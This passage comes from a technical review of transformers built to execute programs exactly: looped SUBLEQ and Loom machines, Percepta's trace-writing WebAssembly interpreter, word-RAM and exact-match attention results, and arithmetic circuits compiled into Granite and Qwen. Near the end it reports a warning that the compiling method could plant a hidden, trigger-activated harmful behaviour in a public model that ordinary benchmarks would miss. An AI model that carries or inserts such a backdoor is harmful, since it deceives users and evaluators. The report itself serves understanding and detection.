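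All the functions run in parallel, so the machine needs nine layers plus the number of layers in its deepest function. Multiplication takes two layers, while addition, subtraction, inverses and square roots take three. A calculator with these operations therefore needs 12 layers. Transposing a matrix, which swaps its rows and columns, takes four layers, so the machine for matrix calculations has 13.

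In these functions, attention does arithmetic as well as lookups. Each entry of a matrix product is a dot product, and so is each attention score, so the scores can contain the entries of the product. Softmax then exponentiates the scores, but when x is very small, e^x is close to 1 + x (e^0.01 is about 1.01005). If the network shrinks the scores enough, it can recover the product by subtracting 1 and scaling the result back up. For inverses and square roots, the heads produce S-shaped curves called sigmoids, which the network adds together to approximate the function. With m heads, the error in a square root shrinks in proportion to 1/m. These results are all approximate, unlike the binary arithmetic of the SUBLEQ machine.

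One of the sample programs inverts a matrix A by Newton's method. It starts with a rough guess X and repeatedly replaces it with X(2I − AX), where I is the identity matrix. If A is just the number 4 and the first guess is 0.1, the next values are 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499, approaching the inverse, 0.25. Each round takes six instructions, and so six passes: two multiplications, a subtraction, a transposition, an update to a counter and a jump back to the start of the loop.

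Other 13-layer machines find the dominant eigenvector of a matrix or train a small neural network by gradient descent. The small network's weights are variables in the machine's memory, and the machine's own weights don't change. One gradient descent program moves to the next training example by editing its own instructions, increasing the addresses in the commands that read the data.

### Loom

Giannou and colleagues specified their weights on paper and left the implementation to future work. In April 2026, Turkcan published Loom, a working looped transformer of the same general kind. It has 22 instructions but only eight layers.

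In the default configuration, Loom's table has 155 rows and 1,024 columns. The scratchpad takes 32 columns, the program's variables take 64, and the other 928 are available for instructions. Integers have eight bits and range from −128 to 127. The network has about 4.7 million parameters, but 99.9% of the weights are zero, and the rest take only 27 different values. Unlike those of an ordinary transformer, Loom's feed-forward blocks can add different constants in different columns.

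The parameters are the same for every program. A user loads a program by filling in the instruction columns, and all variables and intermediate results stay in the table as the program runs. The table never grows, so each instruction takes the same amount of computation. By contrast, a transformer that writes its execution trace as new tokens has a longer input after every step.

Each Loom instruction consists of three numbers, as in the SUBLEQ machine. If the first number is 32 or more, it is an address and the instruction is SUBLEQ. If it is smaller, it is a code for one of 21 other instructions, which include addition, copying, logical operations and several kinds of jump. Numbers below 32 can serve as codes because they would otherwise refer to the 32 scratchpad columns, which programs have no reason to use as operands.

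All 22 instructions share a single subtraction layer. An earlier layer prepares two numbers so that subtracting one from the other gives the right result:

| Instruction | Subtraction that Loom performs |
|---|---|
| Subtract c from b | b − c |
| Add c to b | b − (−c) |
| Increase b by 1 | b − (−1) |
| Copy c to b | c − 0 |
| Logical "and" of b and c | (b and c) − 0 |
| Jump to c | b − 0, leaving b unchanged |

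A new instruction of this sort needs some extra units in the feed-forward block that prepares the numbers, but no extra layer. Turkcan presents the result as an advance from one instruction to 22, which is true compared with the SUBLEQ machine. FLEQ already offered a choice of functions, although it needs a separate block for each one and more layers overall. FLEQ's functions can handle whole matrices, while Loom's instructions give exact results on small integers.

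### Subtracting in one layer

Loom doesn't negate a number and then add. It computes every bit of the difference directly and in parallel.

To find one bit, it takes the part of each number that starts at that bit and runs to the right-hand end, and subtracts one part from the other. Call the difference D, and call the place value of the bit P. If D is negative, the subtraction has to borrow from further left, which adds 2P. The bit is 1 if the result, after any borrowing, is at least P. For 3 − 5 in four bits:

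| P | Part of 3 (0011) | Part of 5 (0101) | D | After borrowing | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0011 = 3 | 0101 = 5 | −2 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 011 = 3 | 101 = 5 | −2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 = 3 | 01 = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 = 1 | 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bits are 1110, which is −2.

A feed-forward block can carry out this rule with six ReLU units for each bit. D is always a whole number, so for any whole number t, ReLU(D − t + 1) − ReLU(D − t) is 1 when D ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Three such pairs of units test whether D ≥ −P, D ≤ −1 and D ≥ P. Twice the number of true conditions, minus three, gives the bit in ±1 form. In the top row of the table, D is −2 and P is 8, so the first two conditions hold and the bit is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. In the bottom row only the first holds, so the result is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, which stands for 0.

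Turkcan proves the formula correct for integers of any length and checks it on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit integers. The addition block in the SUBLEQ machine uses similar thresholds, but only after separate layers have flipped the bits and added 1. Loom skips those steps, which saves two layers. It saves one more by computing the branch flag and the next address at the same time, and another by moving some of the rounding into an existing layer. Together, these savings exceed the one layer that Loom adds for following pointers.

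### One instruction from start to finish

Suppose column 40 holds 5, column 41 holds 3 and the program counter holds 100. Column 100 contains the instruction SUBLEQ(40, 41, 120). One pass through Loom's layers then goes as follows:

| Layer | Task | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the instruction | Matches the program counter with column 100 and copies 40, 41 and 120 to the scratchpad |
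| 2 | Read the operands and prepare the subtraction | Reads 5 and 3, detects a SUBLEQ instruction and sets up 3 − 5 |
| 3 | Follow a pointer or search memory, and round the operands | Has no pointer to follow, so only rounds |
| 4 | Subtract | Computes −2 |
| 5 | Write to memory | Replaces the 3 in column 41 with −2 |
| 6 | Set the branch flag and add 1 to the program counter | Sets the flag because −2 is below zero, and computes 101 |
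| 7 | Choose the next address | Chooses 120 because of the flag |
| 8 | Round the memory and the program counter | Returns every bit to exactly −1 or +1 |

The next pass starts by fetching the instruction in column 120. If column 41 had held 9, the result would have been 4, and layer 7 would have selected 101.

The design has a small gap because, by Turkcan's description, it would miss a SUBLEQ instruction whose first operand is in the second half of the default memory, addresses 64 to 95. Layer 2 detects SUBLEQ by checking a single bit of the first address, the one worth 32. That bit is 1 for column 40 in the example and for every other column from 32 to 63, but it is 0 from 64 to 95.

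### Running C programs

Turkcan also wrote a compiler for a subset of C. It supports integer variables, conditions, loops, fixed-size arrays and simple functions. Multiplying two integers compiles to 22 instructions and takes 24 passes. The sample programs include a sorting routine, the game Snake, a first-person shooter and a Sudoku solver.

Loom's STORE instruction shortens its Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284, and the shorter program fits in a table with a quarter as many columns. The solver keeps the grid in an array of 81 cells and works out which cell to change as it runs, but an ordinary instruction can only write to an address that the compiler has fixed beforehand. Without STORE, the compiler would have to generate a separate branch for every cell, using about 400 instructions for each write. STORE takes the destination from a variable. Layer 2 overwrites the address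 that layer 5 will use, so the write goes to the right cell without any new attention heads. Giannou and colleagues' gradient descent program deals with a similar problem by editing its own instructions.

Turkcan tested Loom on 111 programs, from single instructions to compiled C code with loops of up to 1,000 steps, and all of them passed. An ordinary interpreter that runs the same instructions without the transformer gave identical results on every program tested. This is good evidence that the machine works, but it is weaker than a proof, except for the subtraction. Some instructions depend on conditions that the compiler doesn't check. FIND, which searches memory for a value and returns its address, works only if the value occurs exactly once. If it occurs twice, attention averages the two addresses bit by bit, and the result isn't a valid address.

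In another version of Loom, Turkcan replaced softmax with a rule that gives all the attention to the best match, or half to each of the top two if their scores are nearly equal. The outputs matched the softmax version's in every test. The equal split is needed because reading still relies on averaging the scratchpad with the target column.

Loom is very slow for a computer. A pass takes about 10 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, and the shooting game needs about 500 passes for each update, so each update takes roughly five seconds. Turkcan provides the ordinary interpreter as a faster alternative for interactive use.

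### Doing without attention

In Loom, layers 4, 6, 7 and 8 don't use attention. Feed-forward blocks do the subtraction and the branching, while attention fetches instructions, reads operands and writes results. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (Liang, Sha and colleagues, 2024) constructs a looped network that runs SUBLEQ with 23 feed-forward layers and no attention.

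The network keeps the program, the memory and the registers in one long vector. To read from memory, it multiplies the pointer by a weight matrix whose rows are the memory addresses. The matching row scores log₂(n), and all the others score less. After the network subtracts log₂(n) − 1 and applies ReLU, the matching row has a value of 1 and the rest are 0. The network then uses this pattern to select the right bit from memory. The proof as written multiplies the pattern by the memory's contents. A layer with fixed weights can't do this, but an extra ReLU layer can do the same for single bits.

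The 23-layer figure applies to one-bit data. For d-bit integers, the network repeats its read and write layers d times and its addition layers 2d times. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the nine layers of the SUBLEQ machine, which processes all bits of an integer together.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the abilities of transformers may come more from basic components, such as feed-forward layers, than from their advanced architecture. Their construction shows that a network can run programs without attention if its memory has a fixed size. But each memory address needs its own row of weights, so a larger memory requires a larger network. With attention, one small set of weights can compare any pointer with any column, and more memory requires only slightly longer addresses. Attention mainly gives these machines a way to find things in memory with few weights. It can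 also help with arithmetic, as in FLEQ. Giannou and colleagues point out that a ReLU network needs more layers to compute x² more accurately, whereas two layers with attention are enough for any accuracy.

Liang and colleagues also argue that their network is more efficient, because one pass takes on the order of n log n operations, compared with n² for a looped transformer in which every column attends to every other. This advantage mostly disappears if only the scratchpad columns attend to the whole table, which Giannou and colleagues had already noted is sufficient. The number of operations in the looped transformer then falls to roughly n times the number of rows, which grows with log n.

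### Algorithms on graphs

Looping is also useful for a transformer with one fixed algorithm in its weights. *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2024) constructs such networks for graphs, which consist of nodes connected by edges. In a road map, for example, the towns are nodes and the roads are edges.

An adjacency matrix, the usual representation of a graph, has a row and a column for every node and gives the length of each edge. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis keep this matrix separate from the network's table, because including it would mean that a bigger graph needed a wider network. They add attention heads whose output the network multiplies by the matrix. One such head can retrieve the distances from a node to all its neighbours at once, and the number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

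| Task | Layers |
|---|---|
| Shortest paths (Dijkstra's algorithm) | 17 |
| Breadth-first search | 17 |
| Depth-first search | 15 |
| Strongly connected components | 22 |
| One network for the first three tasks | 19 |
| SUBLEQ, with the graph in read-only memory | 11 |

Dijkstra's algorithm repeatedly visits the nearest unvisited node and checks whether going through it gives a shorter route to any of its neighbours. The network can check all the neighbours in one pass. Finding the nearest unvisited node takes many passes, during which a flag prevents the other parts of the algorithm from changing anything. Breadth-first and depth-first search use the same minimum-finding routine, but on priority numbers instead of distances. Breadth-first search gives each newly discovered node a higher number than the last, so it visits the oldest discovery next, while depth-first search gives each one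 a lower number, so it visits the newest.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis keep the network's width constant by labeling each node of the graph with a point on a circle, which takes two numbers. The points lie closer together as the number of nodes grows, so the precision of the numbers limits the size of the graph. If the graph is too large, the network may give a wrong answer or never stop.

Training might struggle to find weights like the ones in this construction. To decide whether one number is less than another, the network uses a function that rises from 0 to 1 over a very narrow range. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found that narrowing this range shrinks the region of good weights and makes it harder for gradient-based training to reach. They suggest that trained networks that generalise well may use algorithms that avoid this kind of branching.

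## Transformers that execute a program by writing out its trace

Loom and the SUBLEQ machine keep their memory in a table of fixed size and overwrite its cells. A language model that generates text can only add tokens to the end of its input, so it can't overwrite earlier values. It can still run a program if those tokens form an execution trace, a record of the program's state at each step. The model changes a variable by appending a token with the new value, and reads it by looking back for the most recent token that holds a value for that variable.

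*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) compares the trace to a notebook in which each step goes on a new line and earlier lines cannot change. Tzamos and colleagues at the AI company Percepta used this scheme to build a transformer that runs compiled C programs.

### A stack that nothing erases

Percepta's network interprets WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C compilers can produce. WebAssembly programs do their calculations on a stack of values. An instruction takes its inputs from the top of the stack and puts its result back there. To add 3 and 5, a program pushes both numbers and then adds:

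| Instruction | Value written | Stack slot | Change in depth | Depth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push 3 | 3 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Push 5 | 5 | 2 | +1 | 2 |
| Add | 8 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The addition reads slots 1 and 2 and writes the sum to slot 1. The 5 in slot 2 stays in the trace, but the depth is now 1, so later instructions don't read it. Slot 1 occurs twice in the trace, once with 3 and once with 8, and the next read of slot 1 has to return the 8.

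The model needs the current depth to select the right slots. The trace records only changes in depth, so the current depth is their running sum. If all the keys are the same, an attention head attends equally to every position so far and outputs the average change. Multiplying this average by the number of positions gives the depth. After the addition, for example, the average change is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives a depth of 1. An ordinary feed-forward block can only approximate a product of two variables, but Percepta's blocks are gated, which means they multiply pairs of intermediate values.

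The program counter works the same way. Most instructions add 1 to it, and a jump adds the distance to its target. A third running sum tracks how deeply function calls are nested. The method needs more precise numbers as the trace grows, because after a million steps a single push changes the average by only about a millionth.

### Finding the latest value at an address

For memory and stack reads, Percepta's network uses the table lookup that Yang and colleagues analyse, with the factor 2 and the minus sign moved from the query to the key. A write to address j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a read of address i issues the query (i, 1). The score is then

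2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j equals i and at least 1 lower for any other address.

Suppose the trace contains four writes, and the program reads address 3:

| Position | Write | Key | Score | Score + 0.01 × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to address 3 | (6, −9) | 9 | 9.01 |
| 2 | 2 to address 5 | (10, −25) | 5 | 5.02 |
| 3 | 4 to address 3 | (6, −9) | 9 | 9.03 |
| 4 | 6 to address 2 | (4, −4) | 8 | 8.04 |

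The two writes to address 3 have identical keys, so they tie. Tzamos defines the attention rule as an average over ties, which gives 5.5 here instead of the correct answer, 4. The post also says a head must return the most recently stored value but doesn't explain how the network breaks the tie.

A simple way to do this, shown in the last column of the table, is to add a small bonus to each key's second coordinate. The bonus grows with position, so a later write beats an earlier one to the same address. The total bonus must stay below 1, or a recent write to a neighbouring address could win instead. With a bonus of 0.01 per position, this limits the trace to fewer than 100 tokens. A trace of a million tokens would need a bonus below one millionth per position, and numbers precise enough to represent it.

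### Searching without reading everything

An ordinary attention head would make about 500 billion comparisons between queries and keys over a trace of a million tokens. Percepta avoids this by giving every head only two dimensions, so each key is a point in a plane and each query is a direction. The key with the highest score is the point furthest in that direction.

This point is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. Along the relevant part of the hull, the score rises to a single peak and then falls. The search can start in the middle and compare two neighbouring points. If the score is rising, the peak is further along, and otherwise it is further back. Each comparison rules out about half the remaining points, so a search among a million takes about 20 comparisons. The software adds new points to the hull as the network generates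 tokens.

The keys (2j, −j²) all lie on a parabola, so every address is a corner of the hull and the hull excludes none of them. The speedup comes from the attention scores having a single peak. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) reports the same finding from a rebuild of the system, with lookups measured at 35 times faster than a full scan at 50,000 entries.

The fast search assumes hard attention. Tzamos doesn't know whether exact softmax attention can be equally efficient, but proposes an approximation that finds the k best matches and applies softmax only to those. With nested hulls, this would take on the order of k + log n steps for n keys.

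### Percepta's interpreter

The network has seven layers and a 36-dimensional residual stream, split among 18 two-dimensional heads. It has about 63,500 weights, calculated from the published architecture and excluding those for the vocabulary. The WebAssembly program is part of the input.

Each instruction produces at most five tokens. In the example above, "push 3" takes four tokens for the bytes of the number and one for the change in depth. Tzamos reports a speed of more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, with runs of millions of steps. The network also ran a compiled Sudoku solver on a famously difficult puzzle by Arto Inkala, solving it in under three minutes. At 30,000 tokens a second, the network would produce about 5.4 million tokens in three minutes.

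The Sudoku solver shows that an append-only model can backtrack, since it only has to write a new value for a cell it got wrong. Some researchers have argued that models which generate one token at a time are badly suited to Sudoku because they can't take back an early mistake. Tzamos argues that the obstacle is instead the length of the trace that a hard puzzle requires. But the backtracking was in the program that Percepta compiled, so the result is little evidence about whether a trained model would learn to backtrack.

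Tzamos also claims that the network is guaranteed to run a program correctly whenever the program itself is correct, but the post contains no proof. It includes a short definition of the architecture but, as austegard.com points out, came without the code or weights needed to check the claim. It is also unclear how Percepta produced the weights. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter" and then mentions "compilation machinery" for generating the weights. In a comparison with Loom, Turkcan lists the Percepta system's weights as "constructed or trained, unspecified".

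Percepta's second post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*, is about turning programs into transformer weights, according to PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*. Tzamos had suggested this in the first post as a way to avoid writing programs out as tokens.

### Independent rebuilds

The best evidence for the design comes from reimplementations. A software architect and an AI system built the austegard.com version in a day and a half, working only from Percepta's post. Their network has the same width and head size as Percepta's, but it has 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters, and it uses five of its 18 heads. On every test, including programs for Fibonacci numbers, multiplication by repeated addition, and parity, its trace matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token. They found that reading the previous step was simpler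 and more efficient than recovering a running sum from an average. When they tried training a network on traces instead of compiling one, it learned to fetch the right numbers but not to add them reliably.

This confirms that the lookups, stack and jumps work together, but not that Percepta's full WebAssembly interpreter, which is much larger, works. The project's repository, *llm as computer*, has since grown to 55 instructions modelled on WebAssembly, and its Python version runs 1.2 million steps in about half a second.

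*WASM Interpreter Transformer* supports 19 operations and uses the same keys for its lookups. It also uses a parabola to choose its output. When the network has computed a result R, the token for the number t gets the score 2tR − t², which is highest when t equals R. The position vectors depend on the program, and a separate analysis computes them before the network starts, so some of the work of interpreting the program happens outside the transformer. Another project, *Transformer VM*, adds a cryptographic proof that the recorded trace is correct.

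### Why not call an ordinary interpreter?

A language model can already write a program, pass it to an ordinary interpreter and read the result, which takes far less computation than writing out the program's trace. At five tokens per instruction, a transformer that generates 30,000 tokens a second executes 6,000 instructions a second, while an ordinary processor executes billions.

Tzamos replies that with an external tool, the ability to compute stays outside the model, just as building aeroplanes did not give people the ability to fly. The model hands over control and receives an answer without the steps that produced it, whereas a trace shows every intermediate step. Tzamos adds that a system that can't compute "cannot truly internalize what computation is".

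The point about transparency is weak, because an ordinary interpreter can also print its intermediate steps for the model to read. The argument about internalising computation would need evidence from a model that does something besides interpreting code. Tzamos suggests pairing the fast network with a slower general model, or using it to propose tokens for a larger model to check, but reports no experiments with either.

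A better argument for putting an interpreter in the weights is that it might allow training through the computation. Training adjusts weights by working backwards from an error to the values that caused it, which an external tool normally prevents. According to austegard.com, the case for an interpreter in the weights probably depends on whether anyone needs to train this way. But hard attention also gets in the way. If a query changes slightly, the head usually still selects the same position, so training gets no indication of how to improve the query. Training through the interpreter would require softening its lookups, which would make them inexact.

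### Simulating a word-RAM

Most proofs that transformers can compute anything by generating tokens work by having the transformer simulate a Turing machine, which takes far longer than a real computer to reach a distant memory cell. Theorists usually measure algorithms on a word-RAM instead, an idealised computer with registers and directly addressable memory cells of fixed width, called words. A word-RAM program of t steps can take on the order of t² steps on a Turing machine, so a transformer that simulates the Turing machine may need on the order of t² tokens.

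Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, remove most of this overhead by simulating the word-RAM directly. Their transformer records each memory write as a marker, the address in binary and the value in binary. With four-bit words, storing 3 at address 5 looks like this:

```
mem # 0101 # 0011
```

The transformer reads address 5 in two attention steps. The first finds the latest block with that address, and the second fetches the value, which is always a fixed distance after the address. The program counter and registers are also memory cells, so the same mechanism reads them.

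For every token it generates, the network loads the program counter, fetches the operands, executes the instruction and determines which part of the record comes next. For a simple instruction such as addition, it repeats the same calculation for every token of the record and writes one more bit of the result each time.

A simple instruction on w-bit words takes on the order of w tokens. Multiplication, division and remainders take on the order of w², because the network breaks them into smaller steps. Words must be long enough to address all the memory a program may use, so w grows with the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the running time. For a program that runs for a million steps, w is about 20. Ignoring constant factors, the trace has about 20 million tokens if the program uses only simple instructions, compared with up to a trillion when the program is simulated through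 a Turing machine. No method that writes ordinary tokens can do much better, since writing a w-bit number takes on the order of w tokens.

This network stores the program in its weights, whereas Percepta's network takes it as input. A feed-forward block uses the program counter to identify the current line. Longer runs need longer words, which require a wider network and therefore new weights.

Li and colleagues want a network of fixed width, but the bits of a word no longer fit in its residual stream. They represent a number v by the four coordinates (v, 1, −v, −1), scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the numbers are equal and less otherwise, so lookups still work. Writing the number out in binary is difficult. The network can find the last bit of 13, which is 1, and halve the rest to get 6. It then has to keep the 6 while it generates the next token, and a token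 from a small vocabulary can't hold that number.

Li and colleagues solve this either by having the model pass a vector along with each token or by adding a recurrent layer that carries a state from each position to the next. Both versions take on the order of w steps to run simple instructions and on the order of w² steps to run the full set. It is an open question whether an ordinary transformer of fixed width can match this.

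### Attention as a dictionary

All of these machines use attention to find exact matches between addresses, but their attention rules are more general and select the highest score. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) builds the exact match into the rule. In this form of attention, called LEMA, every coordinate of a query or key is −1 or +1. A query attends only to the latest earlier position with an identical key. If there is none, the head returns zero.

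This makes ties harmless and lets software store a head's memory as a dictionary. Each new token requires one lookup and one insertion, and a repeated key replaces the old value. The trace still grows, but the model's working memory grows only when a new key appears.

Brösamle proves two theorems that connect LEMA transformers with word-RAMs. The first is that for every word-RAM, some LEMA transformer produces the same output whenever the machine halts. The number of tokens the transformer generates is at most proportional to the word size times the sum of the machine's step count and output length. The number of distinct keys its heads store is at most proportional to the sum of the memory the machine uses and the word size. The network's depth and width grow with the word size, and its feed-forward blocks also grow with the length of the program.

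Conversely, the second theorem shows that every LEMA transformer has a word-RAM program that generates the same output. The program's length and running time per token are at most proportional to the number of weights in the transformer, regardless of context length. Its memory use grows with the lengths of the input and output, the width of the network, and the number of distinct keys times their length. The machine's words must be long enough to address that memory and to hold the transformer's numbers.

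Converting a word-RAM program to a transformer and back therefore slows it by at most a factor of the program's length times a polynomial in the word size. Its memory grows by at most a polynomial in the word size.

Li and colleagues' attention rule doesn't give an efficient way to simulate the transformer on a word-RAM. The word-RAM would have to find the key with the largest dot product, and no known exact method for this is as fast as a dictionary lookup. Percepta's hull search is fast because its keys have only two dimensions, and even then lookup time grows with the logarithm of the trace's length.

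### Training with exact matches

Like any hard attention, LEMA's rule provides no useful gradient for training, so Brösamle makes two changes. In the backward pass, the step that turns each coordinate into −1 or +1 uses the slope of a smooth curve. The attention also starts out soft. Going back from the current token, each position takes a share of the remaining attention that depends on how well its key matches the query. During training, the threshold for a match rises until only keys identical to the query pass it, and then the shares become closer to all or nothing. Starting with exact matches would fail because almost no query would match any 64-bit key at first.

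Brösamle first trained tiny two-layer networks to recall pairs of symbols. The input lists the pairs, then gives one member of each, and the network has to supply the other. A LEMA network that had seen only lists of 8 pairs in training was almost perfect on lists of 4,096. Gated DeltaNet, an architecture that compresses its whole context into a state of fixed size, failed once the lists got too long. If a symbol occurred with several partners, the LEMA network chose the most recent one, although it had never seen such a case in training. Ordinary softmax transformers divided their predictions among the partners. So the trained LEMA network treats a new pair for the same symbol as an overwrite, as a program's memory must.

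The larger experiments trained language models of 29 to 834 million parameters on web text, and did not test whether they could run programs. From 77 million parameters upwards, the LEMA models predicted text only as well as softmax transformers with 55 to 57% as many parameters. They recalled distant text better than Gated DeltaNet but worse than softmax transformers. One test measured how much an earlier occurrence of a rare phrase helped a model complete it again. At the longest distances, the earlier occurrence multiplied the probability of the correct token by about eight on average for the largest LEMA model, and by about two for Gated DeltaNet.

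The dictionaries also stayed small. After 256,000 tokens, the 834-million-parameter model had about 18,000 entries per head on average, so most new tokens overwrote an existing key. Generation runs at a constant speed until the dictionary is nearly full, and the dictionary can be stored in main memory instead of the scarcer graphics card memory. Training time still grows with the square of the text's length.

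Brösamle attributes part of the gap between these models and softmax transformers to the training method. About 10% of the heads in the largest model never find a match. Training the 77-million-parameter model on five times as much text improved its predictions overall but made its recall of repeated phrases worse at every distance. The soft attention used at the start of training doesn't seem to be the problem, because a model that used it throughout, with ordinary queries and keys, predicted text slightly better than the softmax transformer.

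## Exact circuits compiled into pretrained language models

AI agents can now write exact weights for a small blank transformer. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks for 13 tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, and forbade training. All 26 runs ended with a network that scored 100% on new examples. Adding a circuit to a pretrained language model is much harder, because the builder has to work within the existing architecture and avoid disturbing billions of trained weights.

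### What a real model does to a hand-built circuit

Most of the constructions so far assume that a value the program writes to the residual stream stays unchanged. Current language models normalise the stream before each block, usually with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size. Because a program's variable shares the vector with everything else the model has stored at that position, a stored 5 might reach the next block as 2.5 at one token and as 0.05 at another. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM*, this scaling factor varies more than 250-fold.

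A fixed threshold fails on such values. The ¼ in ReLU(x − ¼), the formula that rounds a blurred bit, is a bias, a constant that the feed-forward block adds. Many current models have no biases. The builder can keep a constant 1 in the stream as a substitute, but normalisation rescales that too. *A CPU Inside an LLM*, by Tanmay Sah, proves that no single bias-free block of the usual kind can output a clean 0 or 1 at every scale, because its output shrinks towards zero along with the scaling factor.

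Lookups are also harder. Many models encode position by rotating each query and key through angles proportional to its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens, not on an address. A head meant to read the token three places back scores 1 at that distance, but with ordinary positive weights other distances can score 0.61 or more, so some attention goes to the wrong tokens. Sah makes some of the weights negative, which lowers the score at every wrong distance up to 1,024 tokens to −0.355 or less. A head with nothing to fetch then attends to its own position, where the value is empty.

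Precision is also a problem, because language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) points out that bfloat16 represents every integer from −256 to 256 exactly, but not every integer beyond that. The next integer it can represent after 256 is 258, and 257 rounds to 256, so a counter that adds 1 at each step would get stuck at 256.

Finally, Tracr's method of giving each variable its own subspace needs unused directions in the residual stream, and a trained model has none. Sah therefore adds new coordinates, widening the stream from 2,560 to 3,700 in one model and to 5,115 in another. This changes the normalisation again, because the root mean square now averages over more entries. Multiplying the old coordinates by √(2560/3700), about 0.83, restores them in the first model. Without the correction, the two models lost 19 and 54 percentage points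 on a test of science questions.

### Cancelling the unknown scale

Normalisation multiplies a variable x and a stored constant r by the same factor, so the ratio x/r does not change. The circuit has to compute this ratio with feed-forward units that pass one number through a function similar to ReLU and multiply the result by a second number.

Sah uses a row of units that differ only in how strongly they amplify their inputs. If t is the constant as a unit receives it, after normalisation and amplification, the unit can output x/r times t²/(eᵗ + 1). This expression is close to zero when t is very small or very large and peaks at around 2. When normalisation shrinks the inputs, units with more amplification take over, and the total hardly changes. Suppose x is 5, r is 1 and each unit amplifies twice as much as the one before:

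| Amplification | Output at factor 1 | Output at factor ¼ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 2.38 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.44 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Total | 5.92 | 5.93 |

The second output column is the first moved down two rows. Multiplying the totals by the constant 0.843 gives 4.99 and 5.00. Most of the remaining error comes from cutting the row off at 1/8. The real circuits use steps of about 1.7, which keeps the spacing error below one part in 100,000.

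A yes-or-no decision takes two layers. The first produces a number that is clearly positive on one side of the threshold and almost zero on the other. The second divides this number by itself. The result is 1, unless the number is too small for any unit in the row to amplify enough, in which case the result is close to 0.

When Sah replaced the row with units tuned to a single typical scale, arithmetic accuracy fell from 96.7% to 8.3% in one model and from 99.7% to 20.0% in the other.

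### Arithmetic in Granite and Qwen

A compiler writes circuits into IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B without using any training examples. The circuits add, subtract and multiply signed integers of up to six digits. They have 1.33 million non-zero weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen, less than 0.06% of each model's weights.

On 1,200 problems, the digits the circuit wrote were correct 99.17% of the time in Granite and 100% in Qwen. Granite also reached 100% when its circuit ran in 32-bit numbers. Sah proves that carries are correct in 32 bits, where the worst-case error stays below the 0.5 that the circuit can tolerate. In bfloat16 the bound is 1.43, so only the tests support the circuit's accuracy there. The circuits' "six-digit arithmetic" excludes multiplications whose product would be too long, such as those with two six-digit factors.

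Sah compares the circuits with fine-tuning on 12,800 examples, using LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the model. The fine-tuned models scored 42.2% and 61.7%. Those figures come from a measure of the model's answer, on which the circuits score a little lower than they do on their own digits:

| Version | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 42.2% | 61.7% |
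| Widened, with the circuit switched off | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| With the circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |

Fine-tuning for only 400 steps made Qwen worse, which looks more like a poor training run than a limit on what training can do. The gap between the last two rows is more informative. Widening the model alone changes little, so nearly all of the gain comes from the compiled weights. This is good evidence that exact and learned computation can share one network, but not that the trained weights already contained such a circuit. Granite failed three quarters of the problems, so it either had no such circuit or did not use it.

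The shared network still has to read what the circuit writes. Granite's vocabulary has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits, but an early version of the circuit wrote its answers one digit at a time. Its arithmetic was almost perfect, yet Granite's accuracy on 60 mathematical word problems dropped from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly failed, the circuit had computed the right result, but Granite misread it, for example as a decimal. Writing answers in chunks of up to three digits solved this. Granite then gave the right answer and continued its sentence in 98% of 50 prompts, and Qwen did so in all 50. On 4,392 questions on reasoning and long texts, both models scored as well as the originals.

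The circuits did not activate on any of the 11,134 inputs they should have ignored. Sah warns that someone could use the same method to insert a harmful behaviour into a public model, and that ordinary benchmarks would not reveal it unless they included an input that triggered it. The behaviour would be easier to detect in the weights, because compiled blocks are extremely sparse and barely connected to the rest of the model.

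### Training a program into the weights

*Tracr-Injection* (2025), by Vergara-Browne and Soto, puts a program written in RASP into a pretrained model by distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. Sah says the method combines a projection that clears a subspace of the existing residual stream with gradient training that distils the algorithm into the model.

The training appears to be necessary. Sah tried a projection of this kind on Granite without training afterwards. The arithmetic circuit was 97.5% accurate, but Granite's perplexity rose from 14 to 1,743. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so Granite could hardly predict text any more.

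Distillation lacks the guarantee that comes with compiled weights, because training only approximates its target. However, it is a closer test of whether gradient descent can find weights that carry out a known program inside a model that also does other things. A person still chooses the program, so success would not show that ordinary training on text arrives at the same one.

### A processor in added layers

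Agrawal (2026), in *Qwenputer*, compiled a whole processor into Qwen 3.5 4B. The processor is a 32-bit core that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set also used by physical chips. It occupies 11 new layers before the model's original 32.

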